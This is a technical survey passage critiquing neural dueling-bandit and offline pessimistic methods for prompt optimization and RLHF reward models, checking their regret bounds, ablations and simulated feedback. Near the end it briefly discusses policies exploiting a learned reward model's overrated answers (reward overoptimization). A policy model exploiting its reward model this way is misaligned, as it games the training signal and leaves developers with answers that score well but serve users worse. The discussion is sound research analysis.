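*Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already applied NeuralUCB to prompt optimization with numerical scores. Its learner, INSTINCT, tries one instruction per round and observes ChatGPT's accuracy with it on a validation set.

A second language model, Vicuna-13B, writes the instructions. It receives examples of the task preceded by a soft prompt, a vector that steers what it writes. The learner searches a pool of 10,000 soft prompts. The learner's network has 100 hidden units and takes as input Vicuna's last-layer representation, a vector of 5,120 numbers. Different soft prompts often lead to the same instruction. When they do, their representations are close together even if the soft prompts are not, so the learner can learn about all of them from one observation.

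Each run starts with 40 random soft prompts, and the learner then chooses 125 more. The table covers the 20 harder tasks out of 30, such as finding synonyms or sorting words. The averages in the second column come from the reported test accuracies.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tasks on which it was best or tied | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTINCT | 59.1% | 11 | 2.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 57.2% | 8 | 2.25 |
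| Promptbreeder | 57.1% | 4 | 2.65 |
| InstructZero | 53.6% | 3 | 3.2 |
| APE | 46.6% | 3 | 3.8 |

InstructZero searches over soft prompts with a Gaussian process, while the other three baselines use a language model to propose and rewrite instructions. INSTINCT's lead over the best of these is small, and it also benefits from tuning, as does InstructZero. In the first of three runs, both methods try nine soft-prompt settings with 165 evaluations per setting, or 1,485 evaluations per method.

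The quality of the candidate pool can matter more than the search method. On a task that asks for the second letter of a word, INSTINCT reached 10% accuracy. When ChatGPT rephrased each instruction before evaluation, accuracy rose to 97%. A regret bound compares the learner only with the best arm in its pool, so the learner can have low regret even if every arm is poor.

INSTINCT also provides the clearest test of the gradient bonus in this literature. Lin and colleagues set the bonus to zero on 16 tasks and left everything else unchanged. The learner can still learn without the bonus because it observes a score for every instruction it tries. Accuracy was higher with the bonus on 11 tasks, lower on four and equal on one. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points, or 2.0 excluding the task of unscrambling words, where accuracy was 41% without the bonus and 65% with it. Lin and colleagues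 call the improvement dramatic, but if the bonus had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time.

Replacing Vicuna's representation with the soft prompt itself slowed learning in the early rounds, but the learner became competitive once it had more data. Vicuna's representation therefore seems to help mainly when data is scarce.

### Preferences from a simulated user

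Lin and colleagues simulated all of the feedback for APOHF, although their paper is titled "Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback". They assigned every prompt or answer a latent score and drew the winner of each comparison from the Bradley-Terry model. Every run lasted 150 comparisons.

| Task | Candidates | Latent score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for 30 language tasks | 200 prompts | ChatGPT's accuracy on 20 validation questions |
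| Image descriptions for four scenes | 200 prompts | similarity of the generated image to a target image |
| Answers to ten questions | 50 answers per question | output of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to rate helpfulness |

The baselines were random search, a linear dueling bandit and DoubleTS, which runs Thompson sampling twice with an ensemble of ten networks. APOHF found prompts and answers with higher latent scores than all three did. On a task that asks for the larger of two animals, the accuracy of its recommended instruction rose from 30% to 55% after 60 comparisons and to 100% after 120. For a question about what to do in Atlantic City, the GPT-2 score rose from 82 to 180 in 20 comparisons, as the recommended answer changed from a paragraph to a long numbered list. The answer may have improved, or the scorer may just give long lists higher scores.

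In the image task, the network's inputs are embeddings of the generated images, not of the prompts. All 200 images must therefore be generated before the first comparison, which limits how much work is saved by asking for only 150 comparisons.

The simulated user is also much more reliable than a person would be. Lin and colleagues rescaled the latent scores to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100 to keep the feedback from being too noisy. The scores of two randomly chosen prompts then differ by more than 5 about 72% of the time, and when they do, the better prompt wins at least 99.3% of comparisons.

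For example, two instructions with accuracies of 90% and 85% differ by one validation question in 20. If accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, rescaling turns this difference into a reward gap of 2.5, and the better instruction wins 92% of the time. A real user would see two answers to a single question. If the answers are right or wrong independently, and the user picks at random when both are right or both are wrong, the better instruction wins only 52.5% of the time. It takes about 1,600 comparisons to establish that preference at two standard errors.

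When Lin and colleagues made the feedback noisier, APOHF's advantage shrank, and at the highest noise level all the algorithms performed alike. The reported gains therefore depend on a user who can reliably detect small differences in average quality.

### Whether the gradient bonus deserves the credit

Lin and colleagues ran two ablations of APOHF's selection rule on the answer-selection task. In the first, they picked both answers at random but kept the embedding, the network and the loss. Performance fell considerably, so the learned reward alone does not explain the results. But this change removes both the greedy first choice and the bonus. With the rescaled scores, most random pairs are lopsided and give little information about which of the top answers is best, whereas a greedy first choice keeps the comparisons near the top.

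The second ablation set the bonus to zero, and performance fell again. Without a bonus, the selection rule always pairs an answer with itself, so the network learns nothing. The drop shows that the learner needs data, but it isn't evidence that gradients are a good guide to which data to collect. Making the bonus ten times larger had little effect.

The bonus may not work as the theory describes for another reason. As in NeuralUCB, the design matrix V combines gradients taken at different weights, and Lin and colleagues also re-initialize the network before every training run. Unless each run starts from the same random weights, a given entry of the gradient corresponds to unrelated hidden units in different rounds, so V would not record which prompts the learner has already compared.

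Neither ablation is the fair test described earlier, which keeps the trained network and picks the second arm at random. Another useful baseline uses no network. It keeps the winner of each comparison and tests it against a prompt that has not yet appeared. After 150 comparisons, it would have tried 151 of the 200 prompts, so if the better prompt always won, it would hold the best one with a probability of about 75%. It would do worse on the answer task, where the 15 comparisons per question would cover only 16 of 50 answers, so a network that generalizes from one answer to another can help more there.

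### Choosing which comparisons to label

Cumulative regret is the wrong measure for a developer collecting training data. Unlike a user who wants good answers right away, the developer doesn't mind showing annotators bad answers as long as the final model is good. The developer can also choose which prompts to send to annotators.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) adapts the dueling method to this problem. In each round, its algorithm, Neural-ADB, selects a context from a given set, then two arms for that context. It chooses the second arm using either an upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling. After observing the winner, it retrains the network. When the budget runs out, it returns a policy that picks an arm for every context. The guarantee is on the worst suboptimality gap, which is the most that the policy's arm falls short of the best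 arm in any context.

The earlier confidence theorem suggests how such a guarantee arises. Suppose the learner always compares the most uncertain pair in the pool. The largest uncertainty then never increases, and the squared uncertainties sum to at most 2c₀d̃, so after T comparisons no pair can have an uncertainty above √(2c₀d̃/T). Apart from the linearization error, a policy that picks the arm with the highest estimate has a suboptimality gap of at most β times this bound. Since β is of order √d̃/κ_μ, the gap is of order d̃/(κ_μ√T).

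The bound for Neural-ADB is of order √(d̃/T), which is smaller than d̃/√T by a factor of √d̃. With d̃ = 100 and 10,000 comparisons, d̃/√T is 1 and √(d̃/T) is 0.1. This rate requires a confidence radius that does not grow with √d̃. For linear duels, Bengs and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by assuming that the smallest eigenvalue of V grows fast enough, and the confidence theorem for Neural-ADB also has a smallest-eigenvalue condition. Such conditions are harder to meet with tangent features because a network usually has more weights than the learner has comparisons, so V never grows beyond its starting value in many directions.

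The experiments use synthetic reward functions and a network of width 50. They use no human feedback or language model, so they do not show how Neural-ADB would perform on real preference data.

### Uncertainty from the language model's own gradients

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate network. It fine-tunes a language model with DPO and uses the model's own implicit reward to choose which pairs of answers to label. It measures a pair's uncertainty as the V⁻¹-norm of the difference between the gradients of the two answers' rewards, and selects the most uncertain pairs regardless of their estimated rewards.

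Storing full gradients would take too much memory, so the algorithm computes gradients only for a low-rank adapter and randomly projects them to 8,192 dimensions. Performance improved up to that size and then leveled off. In each iteration, the current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the algorithm picks 50 of them. It updates V after each pick to avoid choosing similar pairs. If the gradients stayed fixed, selecting in batches would work as well as labeling each pair before picking the next, because V depends on which pairs the algorithm picks, not on which answers are preferred.

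The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions at length. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels, because people had not compared the newly generated responses. The same kind of reward model then scored the trained language models. A selection rule that fits the reward model's biases could therefore score better than it would with human judges.

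ActiveDPO usually achieved higher average rewards than three baselines, although in one setting it was about level with them by the last iteration. The baselines were random selection; APLP, which selects using the difference in estimated reward; and APO, which assumes a linear reward on features from a separate model. APO also did not regenerate its answers with the updated model, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the features. No experiment applies ActiveDPO's selection rule to frozen embeddings from the same language model, so the results cannot show whether the gradients of the lower layers helped.

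Longer answers tend to have gradients with smaller norms, so the original rule favors short answers. Lin and colleagues therefore scale every gradient to norm 1. In their ablation, this improved results on the question-answering task but made little difference on summaries. The scaling departs from the theorem, which bounds the error using the difference between unscaled gradients. If two answers have gradients with the same direction but different norms, the scaled rule assigns the pair an uncertainty of zero, while the theorem's uncertainty is positive.

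The theory is the confidence theorem of Verma and colleagues, with current gradients in place of initial ones. It still assumes a very wide, fully connected network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not yet cover transformers, but argue that existing work and their experiments make an extension plausible. DPO meets the condition of a zero initial reward. However, the lemma behind the linear representation, which holds with high probability over the initial weights, assumes that the list of arms does not depend on those weights. Here it does, because the model being trained also writes the candidate answers.

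### Steering a model while it writes

*T-POP* (2025) uses a neural dueling bandit to adapt a frozen language model to an individual user, so a new user doesn't need a separately fine-tuned copy. It estimates a reward from the user's choices between pairs of responses. At each decoding step, it scores possible continuations by combining the language model's likelihood with the estimated reward.

Any sequence of words is a possible response, so the set of arms is enormous. The regret proof for NDB-UCB requires the second arm to score at least as high as every other arm, including the unknown best one. Choosing a response word by word does not guarantee this, because the best response may begin with words that score poorly. The reward must also rank unfinished sequences during decoding, but the preference data compare finished responses.

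### Outcomes that arrive late

People sometimes answer late or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* assumes that each outcome arrives within M rounds with known probability ρ, and otherwise never arrives. Its neural algorithm, NDB-DF, uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts a win for the first arm as a loss until the outcome arrives and as 1/ρ wins afterwards.

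For instance, suppose the first arm wins 90 of 100 duels and ρ is 0.8. On average, 72 of these wins arrive. Each has a training label of 1.25, so the labels add up to the correct total, 72 × 1.25 = 90.

The same correction makes the estimate noisier. The model assumes that the chance of a duel's result arriving does not depend on who won, so a learner could leave out duels with missing results without biasing its estimate. The table compares the standard errors of the two estimated win rates after 100 duels between the same arms, with ρ = 0.8 and all waiting windows closed.

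| True win rate of the first arm | Missing duels left out | Inverse-probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 90% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 99% | 1.1 points | 5.1 points |

The weighted estimate does worse because it treats an observed loss like a missing outcome. This matters most when the first arm usually wins, and NDB-DF always uses the arm it currently estimates to be best as the first arm.

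The regret proof follows the one for NDB-UCB, with two changes to the confidence radius. Dividing by ρ enlarges the noise term to √d̃/(ρκ_μ). In addition, up to M recent duels may still be waiting for an outcome. Each can shift the stationarity condition by at most 1/ρ, measured in V⁻¹, which adds up to M/(ρκ_μ) to the radius. Up to logarithms, and for a moderate norm bound B, the regret is therefore of order

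((√d̃ + M)/(ρκ_μ))·√(d̃T).

The paper prints the second term with an extra factor of 1/m, where m is the width, so delays would add almost nothing to the bound in a wide network. The factor appears to be an algebra error, because the tangent features are already divided by √m. The theorem's final form, (M/(ρκ_μ))·d̃√T, does not depend on this factor, but it replaces the sum √d̃ + M with the product M√d̃. With d̃ = 100 and M = 10, the sum is 20 and the product is 100.

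The difference affects the choice of window. Suppose each pending outcome has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and d̃ is again 100.

| Window M | Arrival probability ρ | M√d̃/ρ | (√d̃ + M)/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 110 |
| 11 | 69% | 160 | 31 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 503 | 60 |

The simplified bound is smallest when the learner waits only one round and discards 90% of the outcomes. The more careful version is smallest with a wait of about 11 rounds. For observed rewards, the bound of Moghimi and colleagues is better still, because delay adds only a term that grows logarithmically with T.

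The proof is also incomplete. In the original argument, every duel's contribution to the loss is positive, so the penalty cannot exceed the initial loss, and the weights stay close to their starting point. A label of 1.25 exceeds any probability the network can predict, so the loss for such a duel falls without limit as the estimated gap grows, and the argument fails. The penalty still limits how far the weights move, because it grows with the square of the distance. However, a bound based only on this growth allows a distance proportional to the number of rounds t instead of √t, so the required network width would be larger.

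The experiments compare NDB-DF with two other ways of handling delays, leaving out pending duels or filling in the network's current prediction for them. On synthetic quadratic and cubic rewards with 20 arms and 20 features, NDB-DF had the lowest regret. It also had the lowest average regret on 29 instruction tasks with 500 candidate prompts each, where the reward was accuracy on 50 validation questions. The feedback was again simulated. All three methods use the same network and selection rule, so the comparison does not test the gradient bonus.

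The advantage over leaving out pending duels is surprising, given the larger standard errors. The paper attributes it to the removal of bias, but leaving out outcomes that are missing at random causes no such bias. The advantage may instead arise because NDB-DF counts every pending duel as a loss for the current favorite. This temporarily lowers the favorite's estimate and pushes the learner toward other arms, much like extra exploration. Running the baseline with a larger bonus would test this.

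### Why the regret theorem does not cover these uses

With 150 comparisons, the regret bound for NDB-UCB is far from informative. If the largest reward gap is 2, λ = 1, δ = 0.05, c₀ = 3.2 and the norm bound B is zero, the bound is below the trivial limit of 300 only when d̃ is less than about 0.07. A single pair of arms whose tangent features are a squared distance of 2 apart, available in only one round, already adds 0.19 to d̃. With the rescaled scores in the APOHF experiments, the largest gap among 200 prompts would typically be around 55, which makes κ_μ about 10^(−24).

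The networks are also much too narrow. Even with the corrected exponents, the strictest conditions require a width of order T^10, about 6 × 10^21 for 150 rounds, while APOHF uses 32 units per layer. Training is probably not lazy either, because fitting such large scores at this width requires large weight changes, as in the earlier simulations.

A fixed pool of candidates helps the theory because d̃ then grows only logarithmically with T. But the differences between 200 prompts with linearly independent tangent features span 199 dimensions, and 150 comparisons can explore at most 150 of them. If APOHF still finds a good prompt, it must be because rewards vary regularly with the embedding, so that a few comparisons provide information about untried prompts.

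A small norm bound B expresses this regularity, which instructions can easily violate. In one of INSTINCT's runs on English-to-Spanish translation, an early instruction was to translate from Spanish to English, and a later one reversed the direction. The two instructions contain the same words, so an embedding model may place them close together, although only the later one is correct for the task. In the earlier example of opposite rewards at a kernel value of 0.99, the norm bound was 20. With λ = 1 and κ_μ = 0.105, that bound adds about 62 to the confidence radius, although no reward gap exceeds 2.

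## Offline data and preferences between whole trajectories

The dueling algorithms choose which pairs to compare, but a developer who trains a reward model on existing comparisons cannot, and may later use the model on answers that the data barely cover. In control problems such as robotics, people also compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The confidence bound for pairs extends to both cases, but it can become very loose.

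### Why a fixed data set calls for pessimism

An offline learner receives T logged comparisons and must return a policy, a rule that picks an arm in each context. The policy's suboptimality is how far its average reward falls below that of a target policy, usually the optimal one.

Suppose arms A, B and C have tangent features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) and rewards 1, 0 and −1. The data contain 10,000 duels of A against B but only one of C against B, which C happened to win. The table uses λ = 0.11, κ_μ = 0.105 (the slope at the largest reward gap, 2) and β = 24.

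| Arm | True reward | Duels against B | Estimate | Estimate minus β times the uncertainty against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1.57 | −15.2 |

When C wins its only duel, a greedy learner picks C and loses 2. This happens 27% of the time, so the average loss is at least 0.54, however often the data compare A with B. An online learner would soon correct the mistake by dueling C again. An offline learner can only protect itself by ranking arms by the lower end of their confidence intervals, a principle called pessimism, which leads it to pick A.

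Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this problem can persist with any amount of data. In a linear example with four arms, the greedy policy based on maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size T above 1, while the loss of a pessimistic policy falls as 1/√T. In their simulations of this example, the estimated weights converged in the directions that the data covered, but the greedy policy still performed poorly.

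### How well the data cover a policy

Write φ(π) for the average tangent features of the arms that policy π picks, f(π) for its average reward, and w(π, π') for the length of φ(π) − φ(π') in V⁻¹. Take a reference policy π₀, such as the one that produced the logged answers. The pessimistic learner returns the policy π̂ that maximizes

L(π) = (estimated advantage of π over π₀) − β·w(π, π₀).

If the reward is linear in the tangent features and the confidence ellipsoid holds, L(π) never exceeds the true advantage of π and is never more than 2β·w(π, π₀) below it. For any target policy π⋆, therefore,

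f(π⋆) − f(π̂) ≤ L(π⋆) + 2β·w(π⋆, π₀) − L(π̂) ≤ 2β·w(π⋆, π₀).

The last step holds because π̂ maximizes L. The coverage term is w(π⋆, π₀). Unlike the NDB-UCB bound, this one depends on the uncertainty of the target policy, which the learner can't reduce by playing that policy. But the data need not cover bad arms well. If they cover the optimal policy poorly, the same inequality still guarantees that π̂ does nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

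The reference policy cancels the features that arms share, which duels do not measure. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, two arms have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first arm's coverage term grows without limit as λ goes to zero if there is no reference, but it is at most 1 if the second arm is the reference.

The coverage term can be large even when the reference is sensible. Suppose φ(π⋆) − φ(π₀) has a component of length r orthogonal to every logged difference. In that direction V keeps its starting value of λ/κ_μ, so w is at least r√(κ_μ/λ) for any amount of data, and tends to infinity as λ goes to zero. Raising λ doesn't help, because β contains the term B√(λ/κ_μ), so the bound 2β·w never falls below 2Br. With B = 2 and r = 0.5, this floor is 2, the largest possible gap.

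Averages over contexts are easier to cover than single pairs. If the data cover d features evenly, a typical pair has an uncertainty of about √(d/T), and the error bound is of order d/(κ_μ√T). For a linear reward on 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the bound falls below 1 after about 1.5 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. But φ(π⋆) − φ(π₀) is an average over many prompts, so differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If the average is a tenth as long as a typical difference, about 15 million comparisons are enough. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve their bound's dependence on d, T and the coverage term by more than a constant factor.

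Their theorem assumes fixed features. They note that developers also train the layers below the last one, and they leave open how to build a confidence bound for features that change slowly. Lazy training would be one answer, because it keeps the tangent features almost fixed.

### Numerical rewards and NeuraLCB

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, applied pessimism to neural networks trained on logged choices with numerical rewards. Their algorithm, NeuraLCB, is close to NeuralUCB but subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. It goes through the data once, in order. At each step it records the policy that maximizes h(x;θ) − β·w(x), updates the design matrix with the network's gradient at the logged arm, and takes a single gradient step on that observation. It then returns one of the recorded policies at random.

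Its coverage condition concerns probabilities instead of features. In every logged context, the optimal policy must be at most ω times as likely to pick any given arm as the logging policy was. The expected uncertainty of the optimal arm is then at most ω times that of the logged arm. The logged arms' uncertainties sum to order √(d̃T) by the elliptical potential argument, as they would if the learner had chosen the arms.

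A bounded ω is sufficient but not necessary for coverage. If a target policy doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token answer, ω is at least 2^100, or about 10^30, even if the data contain many answers with nearly the same features. The main experiments test an easy case. Their logging policy picked the best of 30 arms 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise, so ω is 1.1.

The theorem states that the suboptimality is of order ω√(d̃/T), which would improve on the average regret of NeuralUCB by a factor of √d̃. The printed proof does not establish this rate, because its confidence radius shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the network width. Every estimate is zero before the first observation, so with a wide enough network this radius would require every true reward to be almost zero. The error arises when the proof multiplies the distance between two weight vectors, which is of order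 1/√m, by a gradient already divided by √m. Restoring the missing √m gives a radius of order T and a bound of order ω√(d̃T), which grows with the amount of data.

*VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) gives a sounder bound for decisions over several steps. With a single step, the bound is of order ω·d̃/√T for a moderate norm bound, and the radius does not vanish as the network gets wider. With d̃ = 10, B = 2, δ = 0.05, ω = 1 and a million context-arm pairs, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, after about 75 million observations.

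In the NeuraLCB experiments, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compared trained networks of width 20 or 100 with linear models on the gradients of the same networks at initialization. The linear models, which the theory analyzes, barely worked on any dataset. A trained network without pessimism did much better on the synthetic rewards, and adding pessimism greatly improved performance on the real datasets. The experiments replaced the design matrix with its diagonal, which may have hurt the linear models more than the trained networks if the linear models' weight estimates also used the diagonal. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the networks were training lazily, as the theory assumes.

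Nguyen-Tang and Arora later found that NeuraLCB with a full design matrix did not always beat the diagonal version. They took this as a reason to doubt that tangent-kernel uncertainty works well in practice for offline learning.

### Sums of rewards and gradients

Let a trajectory consist of N steps with state-action pairs x₁, ..., x_N. (The reinforcement learning papers write H for this number, called the horizon.) If a person compares two trajectories by their total reward, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

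P(first beats second) = μ(Σ f(xᵢ) − Σ f(xᵢ')).

One network can estimate the reward of every step. The prediction for a trajectory is then a sum of network outputs, and its tangent features are the sum of the steps' gradients, each divided by √m. The design matrix records the difference between two such sums,

z = Σ (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ')).

Three quantities grow with N:

- The length of z is at most N times the largest difference for one step. If the steps' differences point in unrelated directions, it grows only as √N. The sum of squared uncertainties in the regret proof has a factor c₀, the largest squared length, and this becomes as large as N²c₀.
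- The linearization error for a pair of trajectories is up to 2Nε, where ε is the error for one step. The bound on how far the weights move does not depend on N, because each comparison still starts with a loss of log 2. Since ε falls as m^(−1/6), keeping 2Nε constant takes a network N⁶ times as wide.
- With step rewards between −1 and 1, the gap between two trajectories can reach 2N, so 1/κ_μ grows as e^(2N).

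| Steps N | Largest gap | 1/κ_μ | Largest growth in the length of z | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 10 | 1 million |
| 50 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 50 | 1.6 × 10^10 |

The last column is optimistic because the width conditions also depend on 1/κ_μ.

Typical comparisons are much less extreme. If the step rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap in total reward between two ten-step trajectories has a standard deviation of 2.2. At a gap of that size, 1/slope is only about 11. The factor of 4.9 × 10^8 is a worst case, and the variance-weighted methods described earlier might remove part of it.

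Comparisons of totals also make it hard to tell which step produced the reward. Suppose steps A and B have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each of 1,000 logged comparisons is between a trajectory that contains both steps and one whose features are zero. If V starts as the identity matrix, the uncertainty about A and B together falls to 0.03, but the uncertainty about A alone is still 0.71. The data therefore provide poor coverage of a policy that takes A without B, even though A appears in every comparison.

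Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for trajectory comparisons when the reward is linear and the learner knows the transition probabilities. The learner can then calculate the expected sum of features under any policy, and pessimism works as before with this sum in place of φ(π). The largest gap in their theorem is proportional to the horizon, so the bound contains the same exponential factor.

When a language model answers a single prompt, the transitions are known because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. A developer can also treat the whole answer as one arm with a single score, so that N = 1. The horizon becomes a problem when the reward is summed over the turns of a conversation or the actions of an agent, and the transitions are unknown when they depend on how a user or a website responds.

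### What unknown transitions add

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner must estimate from the data which states a new policy will reach, and this adds a second source of uncertainty to the bound.

The usual method estimates the value of each state-action pair, which is its reward plus the expected value of the next state. Working backward from the last step, the learner fits a network at each step to the sum of the observed reward and its own estimate of the next state's value. The true function that each network has to fit then depends on the learner's earlier estimates, so it is not enough to assume that the network can represent the true reward. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume completeness, which means that for every possible value function at the next step, the reward plus the expected next value lies in a class that an infinitely wide network can represent with bounded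 weights.

For every step, VIPeR trains M copies of the network on targets with added Gaussian noise and uses the lowest of the M predictions, instead of computing an uncertainty from gradients. The noise is about as large as the confidence radius, so each copy's prediction has at least about a 16% chance of falling below the true value, and the lowest of many predictions almost always does. For a million state-action pairs, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 111 copies, but 10 or 20 worked well in the experiments.

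VIPeR's bound still contains the tangent features. Apart from a small error, it is the confidence radius times the expected total uncertainty over the steps of the optimal policy. If the data satisfy the ratio condition with ω, the bound is of order ω·N^(5/2)·d̃/√T for T trajectories. One factor of N comes from adding up the steps, and another from values that can be as large as N. The remaining √N comes from splitting the data into a separate part for each step, which keeps the value estimate for the next step independent of the data used to fit the current one. If d̃ and ω stay the same, going from one step to ten therefore requires 100,000 times as many trajectories for the same bound.

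VIPeR's data include a reward for every step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, study data that include only the noisy total reward of each trajectory. (This is a different group from the one that developed Neural-LinUCB.) Their algorithm, PARTED, trains a separate reward network for each step so that the outputs add up to the observed total. The tangent features of the N steps are then concatenated rather than added, so a trajectory's feature vector has √N times the norm of a single step's and N times as many coordinates.

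PARTED measures the uncertainty of a single step by setting the other steps' coordinates to zero and taking the length of the resulting vector in the norm weighted by the inverse of the trajectory-level design matrix. The penalty is therefore large if the step's contribution cannot be determined from the totals, as with step A above. A second regression estimates the expected next value and has its own penalty, and the learner subtracts both penalties.

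The stated bound is of order D·N²/√T, where D is the number of directions in the kernels. For linear problems with d features, it is of order d·N³/√T, compared with d·N²/√T when the learner sees every step's reward. The extra factor of N arises because the learner has to work out the step rewards from totals. With ten steps, it takes 100 times as many trajectories to reach the same bound.

The coverage assumption behind the theorem cannot hold as printed. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the logged data to exceed a fixed constant. But the network is initialized with two halves whose outputs cancel, so every feature vector has the form (u, −u), and the data never cover directions of the form (u, u). Even without this construction, the assumption would fail in a wide network, because the eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of φ, which stays bounded, so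 the smallest one shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of weights. A natural fix is to require coverage only in the D directions that the kernel can represent, but the proof would have to be checked under that condition.

### Which combinations have a theorem

The results so far differ in the kind of feedback, in whether the reward is linear and in whether the learner knows the transitions.

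| Data | Feedback | Result for tangent features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the learner, single arms | duels | theorem of Verma and colleagues |
| Logged, single arms | numerical rewards | VIPeR with one step |
| Logged, single arms | duels | assembly of parts; Zhu and colleagues cover linear rewards |
| Logged trajectories, known transitions | duels | assembly of parts; Zhu and colleagues cover linear rewards |
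| Logged trajectories, unknown transitions | reward at every step | VIPeR |
| Logged trajectories, unknown transitions | one total per trajectory | PARTED, if its coverage assumption can be repaired |
| Logged trajectories, unknown transitions | duels | assembly of parts |

For logged duels between single arms, combining the confidence ellipsoid of Verma and colleagues with a pessimistic argument bounds the suboptimality by 2β·w(π⋆, π₀) + 4ε. The ellipsoid holds whenever the choice of pairs depends only on the past, so it covers pairs that someone else chose, and the pessimistic argument needs only the ellipsoid. Every arm that a policy might pick must be in the set on which the reward is linear in the tangent features. The bound also inherits the gap in the slope assumption and depends on the convergence of training, which is unproved.

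For trajectories with known transitions, features summed over the steps replace the features of a single step. This should work with a wider network, but for ten-step trajectories the confidence multiplier β would be at least 1.2 billion. Even for two trajectories compared directly in the data, the error bound would fall below 1 only after about 1.4 × 10^18 comparisons.

With unknown transitions, one could replace PARTED's regression on total rewards with a logistic regression on differences between total rewards, and keep its second regression for the next value. This is plausible, but a proof would still have to show that gradient descent on the logistic loss stays close to the linearized solution for sums of networks. It would also have to turn the confidence bound for differences between trajectories into a valid penalty for single steps. Duels leave some parts of the step rewards undetermined,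 such as a constant that every trajectory earns at its first step, so the penalty has to ignore whatever does not affect the choice of policy.

### Whether the confidence theorem guarantees a reward model's quality

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on comparisons and then trains a policy to produce answers that score highly. Verma and colleagues write that their confidence theorem guarantees the quality of the reward model. But the theorem's error bound for a pair of answers is proportional to the uncertainty for that pair, which can be small for logged pairs and still be large for answers that the trained policy writes.

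For example, suppose an answer's first feature represents its clarity and its second represents its length, and all 10,000 logged comparisons are between answers that differ by 1 in clarity and have the same length. With λ = 1, κ_μ = 0.105 and β = 24, the estimated reward difference for such a pair is accurate to within 0.24. If the policy then learns to write long answers that differ from the logged ones by (0.5, 1.5), the margin is about 12. No reward gap can exceed 2, so the theorem is still correct for this pair but gives no information.

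The theorem also covers only arms that were available in one of the T rounds. A policy generates new answers, and which ones it generates depends on the trained reward model, so the list of arms would have to include every answer the policy might produce. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens, and the width condition that comes from the smallest kernel eigenvalue grows as the fourth power of the list's length. Assuming a bounded norm in the kernel's function space would remove the need for the list in the linear representation, but the linearization error would still have to be bounded over all possible answers.

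The assumption that every eigenvalue of H is at least λ0 guarantees that new answers have large uncertainty, even if they are on the list. If two answers on the list appear in no logged comparison, the difference between their tangent features has a component of squared length at least 2λ0 that no combination of the logged features can reproduce (up to finite-width error). Their uncertainty is therefore at least √(2λ0κ_μ/λ), however many other answers people compare. With λ0 = 0.1, λ = 1 and the same κ_μ and β, the error margin for every pair of new answers is at least 3.5, which again exceeds the largest possible gap. A larger λ lowers this minimum, but never below B√(2λ0). The minimum is lower for a policy's average reward, because the components that the logged data doesn't cover can cancel across prompts. A guarantee for the whole policy may therefore be easier to obtain than one for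 each answer.

Policy training also pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Zhu and colleagues connect their result on greedy policies to a 2022 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the true reward rose and then fell as a policy trained against a learned reward model. A confidence bound that holds for all pairs at once remains valid under this selection. But unless training penalizes uncertainty, the policy tends to favor answers for which the bound is loose.

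Developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the original language model, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for doing so. This penalty depends on how likely an answer was under the original model, not on how well the comparisons determine its reward. Always giving an answer that originally had a probability of one in a billion results in a KL divergence of about 21. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 2.1 units of reward, so the policy will still choose the answer if the reward model overrates it by more than that. Subtracting β·w would penalize uncertainty directly. But with the theorem's β, the learner would reject almost every answer that differs from the logged ones in a new direction. A developer would have to use a much smaller multiplier, for which the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold.
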